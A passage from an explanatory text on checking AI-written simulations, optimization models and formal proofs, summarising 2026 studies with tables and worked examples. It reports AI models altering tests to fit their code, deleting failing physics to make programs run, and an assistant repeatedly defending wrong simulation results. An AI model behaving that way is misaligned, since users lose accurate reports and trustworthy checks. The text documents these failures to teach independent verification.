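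The designers went back to the hand methods of 20 years earlier for the replacement. Most of the new base had already been built when the new computer results arrived, according to Collins and colleagues, two of whom the design firm had hired to study the failure.

### How well AI models test their own code

AI systems can now write finite element programs, and the best ones usually get them right. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) tested 15 language models on 17 programming tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends or how a metal bar deforms permanently. Each model tried each task five times and could not run its code. A program counted as correct if its outputs matched those of a trusted program on every test input.

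In a separate exercise, the models wrote tests for the same tasks. A test succeeded only if it accepted the trusted program and rejected every faulty program the researchers had prepared for it.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

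These rows include the best and worst scores in both columns. The model that wrote the most correct programs wrote tests that worked only half the time, so skill at writing code is a poor predictor of skill at checking it.

The researchers then let six models run and revise their code before submitting it. This often helped, but 249 of the 926 submitted programs were still wrong, even though the model had done some check of its own on each of them.

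The most common weakness, in 73% of the failures, was that the tests covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a three-dimensional program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape. In 70%, the model relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. In 12%, it explained away a discrepancy or changed the test to fit the program. (These shares are approximate. AI judges sorted the failures, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249.)

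In 28.5% of the failures, the program and its tests contained the same mistake. Kimi K3 wrote a program that got a property of a metal wrong, then made the same mistake when calculating the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the researchers' five checks.

People do this too. The programmer who misread "6 minutes per sample" in the earlier example would write a test that expects the analyser to finish 18 samples in three hours. The test would pass, but this would show only that the programmer was consistent. Adding more tests won't help if their expected answers all come from the same misreading.

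Hamdi and colleagues split the work between two models. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the original task description without seeing the source code. Only the tester could approve a submission. With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, the estimated chance of getting three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. Working alone and without running code, Fable scored 79.4% and Astra 68.8%. The pair could also run programs and revise them repeatedly, so the tester's independence may not explain the whole gain. The tester still approved 6 wrong programs out of 85, or 10 when the models swapped roles.

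### Independent checks

In a good check, the expected answer comes from somewhere other than the program or its author's reading of the task. A reader who can't program can do several such checks on an AI's output. The table applies four of them to the two coding faults from the earlier laboratory example. Here both programs are supposed to simulate the morning rush, when 42 samples arrive and the analyser can process 30.

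| Check | The program empties the queue every hour | The program reads "6 minutes per sample" as "6 samples per hour" |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand calculation:** 42 − 30 leaves 12 waiting | Finds the fault: the program shows 4 waiting | Finds the fault: the program shows 24 waiting |
| **Conservation balance:** arrivals equal samples processed plus samples waiting | Finds the fault: 8 samples have vanished | Misses it: 18 + 24 = 42 |
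| **Limiting case:** 10 evenly spaced arrivals an hour should cause no queue | Misses it: there is no queue to empty | Finds the fault: the queue grows by 4 an hour |
| **Second solver:** someone else writes a program from the original request | Finds the fault unless the other program has the same bug | Finds the fault unless the other author misreads the phrase too |

The hand calculation works best here because the problem is small. For a large simulation, it may give only a rough figure for one quantity, though that would have been enough at Sleipner. Conservation balances and limiting cases are quick to check and apply to almost any model, but passing them proves little. They are among the general properties that gave the AI models false confidence.

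Limiting cases can still catch subtle faults. In one of the two-model trials, Fable wrote a program for a stretchy material that matched an exact solution almost perfectly. Astra then tested the program by moving every point on the boundary sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with the boundary, but one did not, and Fable traced the fault to an incorrect derivative.

Running a second solver takes the most work of any check, and agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than agreement with an exact solution. The manual for Nalu, a program that simulates fluid flow, says such comparisons are not rigorous because the other program has errors of its own. A disagreement is more informative, since at least one of the programs must be wrong or too coarse. After the Sleipner accident, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF recalculated the forces with different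 software and got much higher values. The designers could have made that comparison before they built the base.

If an AI writes the second solver, it should be a different model working from the original request in a new conversation. An AI given the first solver, or a summary of it, may copy its assumptions. Even solvers written separately will share any mistake in the request.

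## Checking that an AI-written simulation models what was asked

A program can accurately solve equations that are not the ones the user wanted. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system how much heat escapes through an oven wall. The inner face is at 100 °C, and the wall carries 30 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between its faces. The outside air is at 20 °C and removes 2 watts per square metre for each degree that the outer face is hotter than the air. The outer face therefore settles at 95 °C, where the wall supplies 30 × 5 = 150 watts per square metre and the air removes the same amount, 2 × 75 = 150.

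Suppose the AI's program holds the outer face itself at 20 °C. The program then has the wrong boundary condition, which is the rule a simulation applies at the edge of the region it models. It calculates a heat loss of 30 × 80 = 2,400 watts, which is 16 times too high. Yet it runs without errors and shows a smooth fall in temperature across the wall. The heat entering the wall equals the heat leaving it, and a finer grid gives the same answer. Only a check that starts from the original request, such as a hand calculation, would find the mistake.

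AI models do make this mistake. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* describes a model that was asked for air cooling at a boundary but fixed the temperature there instead, which made the simulated temperature nearby wrong by about 80 degrees. In another case, a model left out a heat source inside a solid object, and the simulation still ran.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls such faults silent errors. In its example, a user asks for a simulation of moving atoms with time steps of 2 femtoseconds. If the AI sets 1 femtosecond instead, the program only takes longer, but if it sets 3, the program gives wrong results without crashing. The same prompt can produce a flawless simulation on one run and a silent error on the next.

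### Rebuilding the equations from the code

An AI model may explain the right equations in its reply and still leave a term out of the code. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* therefore proposes working out the equations from the code itself. The method relies on a feature of MOOSE, an open-source simulation program. A MOOSE input file lists building blocks, each of which adds a known term to the equations. One block adds heat conduction, for example, and another adds a heat source. With a lookup table, an ordinary program can rebuild the equations without any help from an AI:

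1. It reads whether the file describes a steady state or a change over time.
2. It looks up each block and records the term, the variable and the coefficient.
3. It records the boundary conditions, starting values and material properties.
4. It lists any block that the table does not cover.

The program then compares the result with a description of the intended equations and calculates a score:

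fidelity = 1 − (total weight of failed checks) / (total weight of all checks)

The researchers chose the weights, which are 4.0 for a missing rate-of-change term, 3.0 for a wrong main term, 2.0 for a wrong type of boundary condition, 1.0 for a wrong value and 0.7 for a missing source. They treat a simulation as faithful if it scores at least 0.85.

Suppose the oven wall also contains a heating element. In a simplified version of the score, the checks and their weights are conduction (3.0), the heat source (0.7) and two boundary conditions (2.0 each), for a total of 7.7. Getting one boundary condition wrong gives 1 − 2.0/7.7 = 0.74, which fails. Leaving out the heating element gives 1 − 0.7/7.7 = 0.91, which passes. The researchers give sources a low weight because a missing source changes the quantities more than the structure of the equations. That may be sensible for comparing AI models,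 but an engineer could still receive a passing simulation that omits the heater. Anyone using this method should read the list of mismatches rather than rely on the score.

### Repair guided only by whether the code runs

The method was tested on MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests, each with a reference input file written by an expert. The requests cover problems such as heat flow, the bending of solids and flow through porous rock. AI models wrote an input file for each request, then revised it using either only the messages from running the code or a report on how the rebuilt equations differed from the intended ones.

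| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Run messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Run messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Run messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

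With run messages alone, 39% to 40% of the 220 cases ran but fell below the threshold, which is about half of the programs that ran. Feedback on the equations reduced this to between 28% and 31% of cases, or about a third of the programs that ran. A simulation counted as having run if it started solving or went two seconds without an error, so some of these programs may have failed later.

Giving a model the run messages can make its program worse, because the easiest way to stop an error is often to delete the block that causes it. In one case, a model had written a partly correct simulation of a solid under load but had not defined the material's stiffness. When asked to fix the file, it deleted the stress terms. The new file contained no physics, and its score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another case, a model restructured a whole file to repair a small mismatch in a material property and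 dropped two of the three boundary conditions.

The researchers also told DeepSeek V4 Flash that, when the full problem was difficult, it should produce a minimal program that would run. With this instruction, the number of programs that ran on 20 hard cases rose from 4 to 16. One of them was supposed to simulate heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional steel part, but it modelled only heat, and only along a line.

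### What the fidelity score misses

The score can miss wrong numbers because it checks coefficients that appear directly in a term but not always those set through a material's properties. One request specified a thermal conductivity of 3 and the AI wrote 0.3, so heat spread ten times too slowly in the simulation even though the equations were right. Of 766 imperfect programs that models wrote without any feedback, 12.5% had only errors of this kind, and their average score was 0.94.

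Equation feedback may even have made the numbers worse. All three models in the table scored lower on coefficients with equation feedback than with run messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.633 with equation feedback and 0.745 with run messages. The researchers built a second check for material values. It found 32 poor matches among the 176 programs it could compare, all of them with high fidelity scores. In a follow-up on 22 such cases, a model that received the list of mismatches corrected nearly all of them.

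The researchers took the intended equations from the experts' files when they graded the final programs. During repair, the equations came from the AI's own reading of the request, as they would in ordinary use. If the AI misreads "air at 20 °C" as "outer face at 20 °C", its code will match its reading and the feedback will show no problem. A person should therefore check the reading before the AI writes any code. The reading is much shorter than the program, and an engineer who has never used MOOSE can still spot a wrong boundary condition in it.

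The method also needs software whose building blocks have fixed meanings. The researchers extended it to four similar systems in small trials, but an AI-written program in ordinary Python has no lookup table for such meanings. *Solver to System* (2026) studies the harder problem of whether language models can recover the physics from existing simulation code. The hospital laboratory's manager could give the program to a different AI model, without the request, and ask which samples the program counts, when they arrive and in what order the analyser takes them. The manager could then compare the answers with the request. This is less reliable than a lookup table because the second model may misread the code, but it could reveal that a program meant to count only urgent samples counts all of them.

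### Checking the inputs and outputs

The *OceanCoder* audit described earlier also shows which checks catch which errors. It compared several automatic checks with the researchers' own manual inspection, which found 52 of the 100 programs wrong.

| Checks used | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 22 | 0 |
| The program runs and its model inputs match the request | 6 | 0 |
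| Raw outputs match the reference exactly | 0 | 13 |
| Full set of run, input and output checks | 0 | 0 |

The input check opens the model that the solver saved and compares its settings with the request. It caught all 16 programs with a wrongly configured model. One task was to simulate two lines lowering a 65-tonne load to the seabed. The program used lines 55 mm thick instead of 70 mm, with little more than half the requested stiffness. As a result, the simulated load touched the seabed 0.93 seconds early and hit it with 37% too much force.

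The other six programs simulated the right system but extracted the wrong result. One reported a force of +607 kilonewtons, but in the requested direction it was −607, so an engineer who used the figure would have had the force acting the wrong way. The output check caught these errors by recalculating each result from the saved simulation.

Output checks can reject correct programs over differences that don't matter. Of the 13 programs falsely rejected, ten differed from the reference only in labels with no physical meaning, and two gave equivalent directions on either side of the 0°/360° boundary. The full set of checks allows for such differences and agreed with the manual inspection every time. But the sample included only 52 wrong programs, so the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also had reference simulations for their tasks, which someone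 with a new problem will usually lack.

Without a reference for comparison, many people check whether a simulation obeys general physical laws, but a simulation of the wrong problem can easily obey them too. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a request to inject carbon dioxide underground at 2 kilograms a second for 1,460 days and then monitor it until day 3,650. The AI's input files used 5 or 10 kilograms a second and never stopped the injection. At the higher rate, the simulation would have stored 12.5 times the requested amount by day 3,650. It still passed the mass-balance check, because the increase in stored gas equalled the amount injected.

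In a separate test, the same researchers gave the sealing rock the same permeability as the rock meant to store the gas. The simulation again passed every physics check. As a remedy, they had ordinary code build the injection schedule from the requested numbers, then compare the input file and the amount of stored gas with the request. All five new runs followed the schedule.

### Results on newer models

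Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes than those in the MooseBench study, but there is little direct evidence. *OceanCoder*, from November 2026, tested ChatGPT-6 Sol on 665 ocean-engineering tasks. About 27.5% of the model's programs ran and 7.8% were correct, so more than 70% of those that ran were wrong. The test was harsh because the model had to use specialised software and had one attempt at each task, with no chance to correct errors.

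The small model that the researchers fine-tuned for this software did much better, with 51.4% correct. It got 89% right on tasks that only changed the numbers in a familiar kind of simulation, but 11% on tasks that changed the structure of the system, such as adding a line segment with different properties. Practice with the software and with similar tasks may therefore matter as much as how recent the model is.

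### A graphene reactor built with AI help

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) followed one project from start to finish. The project aimed to simulate a reactor in which methane, hydrogen and argon flow through a heated tube, and carbon from the methane forms graphene, a sheet one atom thick, on copper foil. The lead researcher could program a little but had never studied fluid mechanics or heat transfer. The AI assistants were GPT-5.4 (replaced late in one trial by GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6.

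When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in one prompt, every attempt failed to converge. The researcher then built it in six stages and wrote down a numerical criterion before starting each one.

| Stage | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|
| 1. Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube and 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2. Methane | No loss of methane anywhere without reactions |
| 3. Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
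| 4. Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up by as much as its falling density requires |
| 5. Methane in gas of varying density | Mass balances within 1%, with no loss of methane without reactions |
| 6. Graphene growth | Coverage stays between 0 and 100%, methane balances within 0.3%, and switching off the reactions restores the stage 5 result |

At stage 3, GPT set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 metres a second. The correct speed is 3.45 metres a second. At the reactor's low pressure and 300 K, the gas supply expands to about 1,750 cubic centimetres a second, and dividing that by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives the speed. The criterion did not catch the error because it tested only the ratio between two speeds, and a simulation can have the right ratio at any inlet speed. The error survived 13 further prompts, until well into stage 6. Chiang and He call this silent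 drift, in which a wrong value passes from stage to stage because nothing forces anyone to check it again.

Both assistants also chose the wrong equation for how the flow carries methane along the tube. The correct term is ∇·(ρuY), where ρ is the density of the gas, u is its velocity, Y is methane's share of its mass, and ∇· means the net flow out of each point. The assistants used ∇·(uY), which leaves out the density.

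The density matters because the gas heats up by 970 degrees. Suppose methane makes up 0.25% of the gas everywhere. As the gas warms, its density drops to about a quarter and it flows about four times faster, so ρu and the methane share Y both stay the same. Without ρ, the faster flow appears to carry away four times as much methane. The equation can then balance only if Y falls, so the simulation loses methane that no reaction has used.

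In one version of the simulation, this false loss was a dip in the methane share around the copper foil, from 0.2500% to 0.2483%. In another, which effectively removed the flow term to get rid of the dip, the share fell to about 27% of its inlet value. Both looked like methane turning into graphene, which the researcher expected to see. Chiang and He call such a result a false summit, meaning that the simulation converges and looks plausible but its physics is wrong.

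### An assistant that defended wrong results

The most worrying errors came at stage 6, after the researcher had given Claude explicit instructions drawn from published work. As graphene covers the foil, less bare copper remains and growth should slow. Claude's first version left out the factor that slows it. The second fixed this but used a constant methane level instead of the local one and contained a unit error. The third inverted a density formula, and graphene covered 98.5% of the foil in half a second.

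Claude defended all three versions with the same argument, that the reactor has a low Damköhler number, meaning the reaction is slow compared with the arrival of fresh gas. When the researcher questioned the half-second result, Claude repeated the argument, then expanded on it, then reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. The researcher found the faults only by checking the equations and code by hand.

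The argument sounded expert but did not address the problem. A low Damköhler number can explain why the methane level hardly changes, but not how long the foil should take to fill, which is easy to estimate. A full layer of graphene needs about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles of carbon per square metre, and the corrected Claude model deposits about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles per square metre each second. At that rate, the foil takes roughly 90 seconds to fill, so half a second was nearly 200 times too fast.

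An explanation supports a result only if a wrong result would have been harder to explain. GPT used the same Damköhler argument to defend a simulation in which a bug had stopped almost all the growth. An argument that can defend both almost no growth and growth 200 times too fast doesn't help the researcher decide which simulation is right. An AI may also repeat a mistake from its code in its explanation, as it can in its tests, and asking for more detail then produces a longer defence of that mistake.

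Asking an AI to look for faults has the opposite weakness. Taverniers and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 12 faulty input files and 12 valid ones. It identified the contradiction in every faulty file, but it approved only one of the valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. An alarm from this reviewer is therefore almost no evidence that a file is faulty. Its specific objections are still useful, because a person can check each one against the request. Likewise, an assistant's explanation becomes useful when it contains a calculation that someone else can redo.

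### Better criteria for each stage

Chiang and He recommend keeping the stages but choosing criteria that would have caught these errors. The researcher should calculate the inlet speed independently at stage 3. At every stage with methane, the researcher should switch off the reactions and reject the model if the methane share differs by more than 0.01% between inlet and outlet. At stage 6, the researcher should estimate how long the foil takes to fill and, whatever the assistant says, investigate any simulation in which it fills more than ten times faster.

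These are good tests, but the methane test should cover the whole tube, because the inlet and outlet values could be equal even with a dip in the middle. The speed criterion at stage 3 also needs correcting. It requires the centre speed to be twice the average, which is right for smooth flow in a round pipe, but the paper's model is a flat cross-section, where the ratio is 1.5. A correct model could therefore fail the test, and an assistant told to pass it might break that model. Someone has to check the criteria too, even when they are set in advance.

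The evidence for the remedy is also limited. The project covered one reactor, and the one researcher who ran it also classified the errors. Simulations built in stages converged while those from single prompts did not, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the criteria from that of building a smaller model first. Chiang and He devised the sharper tests after finding the errors and have not tried them on a new project.

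With instructions from published work, the number of prompts at stage 6 fell from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, though some of the drop may reflect the researcher's growing experience. The instructions did not prevent the three errors that Claude defended.

A simulation can pass every stage and still be inaccurate. All the final models met the criteria, but in the same units, carbon deposits about ten times faster in the Claude model than in the GPT models. They cannot all be right about the real reactor. The researchers had not adjusted any of them to measured growth rates, and choosing between them would require measured data.

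The hospital manager could use the same approach with much simpler arithmetic. The earlier checks still work for the first two versions of the program: evenly spaced arrivals of 10 an hour should cause no queue, and the morning rush should leave 12 samples waiting. The third version lets urgent samples go first. It should still leave 12 waiting, because priority changes the order of the samples, not how many the analyser can process. The fourth version stops the analyser for one hour during the rush, which should leave 22 waiting. If it shows 12, the breakdown is probably missing from the model, even if the AI explains the result convincingly.

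## Checking optimization models and formal proofs against the request

An optimization model describes a decision as quantities to choose, limits to respect and a goal to maximize or minimize. A program called a solver then finds the best choice. Suppose a workshop earns a profit of 5 on each unit and can sell 40 units. Each unit takes 2 hours of labour, and the workshop has 100 hours, enough for 50 units. If x is the number of units, the model is:

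maximize 5x, subject to x ≤ 40 and 2x ≤ 100

The best plan is to make 40 units for a profit of 200.

Now suppose an AI system leaves out the labour limit. The solver still gives the correct profit of 200, because demand runs out before labour does. But if demand rises to 60, the faulty model predicts a profit of 300, when the workshop has only enough labour to make 50 units, for a profit of 250. A manager can find the fault by setting the labour hours to zero. At the original demand, the model still gives a profit of 200, even though the workshop can't make anything without labour.

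Researchers usually grade AI-written optimization models by comparing the optimal value with a known answer, so they would have marked this one correct. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how often this comparison misses an error by putting single errors into correct models. Of 5,545 models, each with one of eight kinds of error, 1,321 (about 24%) still gave the right optimal value.

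### Changing the numbers and solving again

Li and Hai turned the manager's trick into a systematic method. Someone, usually an AI, first labels each number in the request by its role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. Software then changes the numbers, solves the model again and compares the result with rules that hold for every correct model. The main families of tests look like this in the workshop:

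| Test | Change | Rule for a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | Raise labour from 100 to 120 hours | Profit does not fall |
| **Curvature** | Add labour in equal steps, allowing fractions of a unit | No step adds more profit than the step before |
| **Crush** | Set labour to zero when the workshop has promised a customer 10 units | No plan is possible |
| **Prohibitive limit** | Raise the labour for each unit to 1,000 hours | Profit is the same as if the workshop did not make the product |
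| **Annihilation** | Set every requirement to zero in a model that only minimizes cost | Cost is zero |
| **Exchange** | Swap all the numbers of two products that face the same kinds of limits | Total profit does not change |

The manager's zero-labour test resembles the crush test, but the crush test applies only when the change makes every plan impossible. Without a promised delivery, making nothing is still allowed, so the prohibitive limit covers this case instead. If each unit took 1,000 hours, the workshop couldn't finish even one, so the profit should be zero, but the faulty model still gives 200.

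A failed test proves that the model is wrong, because the rules are theorems about all correct models. A faulty model can still pass, however. The faulty workshop model passes the direction test because its profit stays at 200 with 120 hours of labour, and the rule is broken only if profit falls.

An earlier method called ReLoop cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its original size and flags the model as possibly missing a limit if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. Correct models often fail this test. For example, if the best plan leaves a depot closed, shrinking that depot's capacity doesn't change the optimal value. Li and Hai's version of the ReLoop test flagged 54.9% of 326 correct models, while their own tests flagged none.

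The new tests also caught 56.1% of 3,361 core errors. They caught every model that maximized when it should have minimized or vice versa, 73.3% of models with a limit in the wrong direction, and 42.9% of models with a missing limit. A comparison with the known answer would have passed all 1,321 faulty models that gave the right optimal value, but the new tests caught 40.4% of them. Checking a model took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds.

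However, these detection rates come from problems with a reference formulation, which the software used to determine when a test such as the crush test applied. Someone with a new AI-written model rarely has one. Without it, detection across all the errors in the study fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and detection of missing limits fell to zero, because a model that omits the labour limit gives the software no indication that labour matters.

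The workshop manager knows that labour matters and, unlike the software, can list the real limits and set each to zero. Li and Hai's system also has a partial safeguard. An AI lists the numbers in the request before it writes the model, and the software rejects a model that leaves out a listed number. This would catch the missing 100 hours, but not a limit that the request never mentioned.

The promise of no false alarms also depends on correct labels. In a trial where an AI assigned the labels, the tests flagged 155 of 562 models whose optimal value was right. A review traced about 77% of these flags to labelling mistakes, such as treating the hours per unit as a total capacity. The rest were on models with real defects, but the failed test identified the defect in only five cases. Skipping tests whose labels conflicted with the model cut the 155 flags to 13, but also lowered the share of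 wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

### Errors that the tests miss

Some errors pass all of these tests. If the AI adds a needless limit of 10,000 units, only a test that pushes production that high will reveal it. The tests also miss a mistake that multiplies the whole objective by a constant. With a profit of 10 a unit instead of 5, the workshop would still make 40 units but expect to earn 400 instead of 200.

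This second error doesn't change the best plan, so Li and Hai call it harmless. It is harmless if the manager only wants to know how many units to make, but not if the manager also uses the profit figure to decide whether the workshop can afford its rent, which is a different context of use.

A unit error in a single number is almost as hard to catch. Suppose the workshop makes chairs (profit 5, 2 hours each) and tables (profit 8, 4 hours each), with 100 hours of labour and unlimited demand. The best plan is 50 chairs, for a profit of 250. If the program wrongly multiplies the chairs' labour by 10, the solver recommends 25 tables, for a profit of 200. The model still passes those tests, because adding labour hours raises profit and setting a prohibitive labour time for chairs removes them from the plan.

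The exchange test detects the fault. After the swap, tables have a profit of 5 and take 2 hours, so the faulty model recommends 50 tables for a profit of 250. A correct model would have given 250 both before and after the swap. But the test only works when a problem has two products described by the same kinds of numbers, and many problems don't. The tests caught 38.8% of these unit errors, nearly all of them through the exchange test.

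### Using a second language model as reviewer

A language model can review an optimization model by reading it alongside the request. Li and Hai compared several reviewers against their own tests, using 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Faulty models caught | Correct models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification tests | 47.7% | 0% |
| ReLoop-style test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
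| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five reviews | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The best language model caught about twice as many faults as the tests. Combining the two barely improved coverage. Excluding the two kinds of error that the tests cannot detect, the tests found only one fault out of 108 that the language model had missed. But if the labels are right, a failed test proves there is a fault and shows which number to look at, whereas someone still has to check a language model's objection.

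Most of DeepSeek-V4-flash's false alarms were about models that allowed fractions of a unit, which the reference formulations also allowed. A workshop manager might still welcome that objection, since products such as chairs have to be sold whole. Some of these alarms may therefore point to a gap in the request.

Language models can also supply constraints that a request leaves unstated. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about moving as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. GPT-4o-mini left out the constraint that the water entering each intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it, because the request didn't mention this constraint. When the researchers asked for the standard model of this type of problem, the AI included it.

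Opt-Verifier uses this knowledge in two checks. In the first, one AI agent translates the finished model back into a description of its structure, and another compares that with the structure of the original problem. In the second, one agent explains the solution in plain language and another looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. Across five benchmarks, the system solved 64.3% of problems, compared with 32.7% for a standard prompt. Some of this gain probably came from giving the AI the problem's structure at the start. The score also depends only on whether the optimal value is right, so the workshop model with no labour limit would have counted as correct.

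*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins the review earlier, before the AI has written any mathematics. The system lists the facts in the request, the ambiguities that could affect the model and how it has resolved each one. A language model checks this list, then the mathematical formulation and finally the code. A person can check the list too, as with an AI's reading of a simulation request, and the workshop manager would quickly notice if it said "fractions of a unit allowed".

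### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians and AI systems increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a proof that passes is almost certainly free of logical error. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended.

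The extreme value theorem is a good example. It holds that a continuous function f on a closed interval [a, b] reaches a maximum somewhere in that interval. Here are three statements that an AI might write when asked to formalize it, with f as the temperature during one day:

| Formal statement, for continuous f and a ≤ b | Meaning |
|---|---|
| There is a c in [a, b] such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ f(c) | The day has a hottest moment |
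| For every x in [a, b], there is a c in [a, b] such that f(x) ≤ f(c) | For every moment, some moment is at least as hot |
| There is a number M such that, for every x in [a, b], f(x) ≤ M | The temperature never exceeds some limit |

All three are true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of any of them, but only the first is the extreme value theorem. The second reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", which makes it trivial, because every moment is at least as hot as itself. The third is easier to mistake for the extreme value theorem because it takes real work to prove, but it doesn't establish that the temperature ever reaches its highest possible value.

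The proof of the second statement never uses the assumption that f is continuous. An unused assumption often means that the statement is weaker than its author intended.

Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If an AI records a shop's stock as a natural number, it can prove that stock never falls below zero under any sales plan, including one that sells three units when the shop has two.

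Even the guarantee about the proof depends on how people run the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let incomplete proofs appear to succeed, and at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. An AI can also "prove" a claim by citing an axiom that somebody has added to the file. Users should therefore run a current version and check which axioms the result depends on.

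### Erdős problems 124 and 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard first asked for an expert to confirm that the formal statement was right.

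Bloom replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, and the solution did not appear to apply to the harder one, from a 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly in 1997.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the case as a faulty translation into Lean, but this seems too simple, because the easier version came from Erdős. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind and university researchers on the collection that contained the Lean statement, adds that the statement did include an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof didn't use that assumption, so it was stronger than the statement required.

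Problem 728 had a fault in its original wording. It concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

For example, a = 6, b = 5 and n = 10 give a gap of 1. The left side is 86,400, which divides 3,628,800 exactly 42 times. But setting b = n is a loophole because it makes the two sides identical. The division then always works, and the gap is a. Taking a = b = n = 10 gives a gap of 10, and larger numbers can give gaps of any size.

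The website's contributors reconstructed what Erdős had probably meant. One way to close the loophole is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for a small positive ε, so neither can equal n. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this reconstruction was only a few months old when AI solved the problem, which helps explain why nobody had published a solution.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) records that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The wording on the website was still vague, and after some discussion the contributors decided that the proof was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed on, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on 6 January.

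The final theorem is that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and ½, infinitely many triples satisfy the division with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. A reader can confirm that the proof doesn't rely on the loophole, because it sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, with k tiny compared with m, so both a and b are close to half of n.

The kernel accepted both the 4 January and the 6 January proofs, but only people who understood the problem could decide which one answered Erdős's question.

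### How common the defects are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, a total of 10,318 statements. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a serious defect, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. These figures are not error rates, because many warnings are harmless, some variants contain the same problems, and half of the 398 arise because problems in one benchmark are stated as axioms.

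*Formal Conjectures* gives a better estimate. The collection contains 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have fixed 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. When they audited 100 statements from an early release, they found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. The collection was carefully reviewed, so statements that an AI writes for a single user may well be unfaithful more often.

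The maintainers use several checks that would also work elsewhere. They prove small test statements about each new definition, much as the workshop manager tries setting labour to zero. They also run AI provers that try to prove and disprove the statements, since a surprisingly easy success often means that the statement was written incorrectly. They publish statements before anyone has solved the problems, so a solver can't quietly switch to an easier problem. The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in 2026 used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes.

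Language models can review formal statements too, but they raise many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes testing a formal statement by its consequences. An AI works out what should and should not follow from the original sentence, and a prover checks whether the same holds for the formal version. The paper reports that this method catches 89.6% of unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a language model acting as judge, and wrongly rejects 3.0% of faithful ones.

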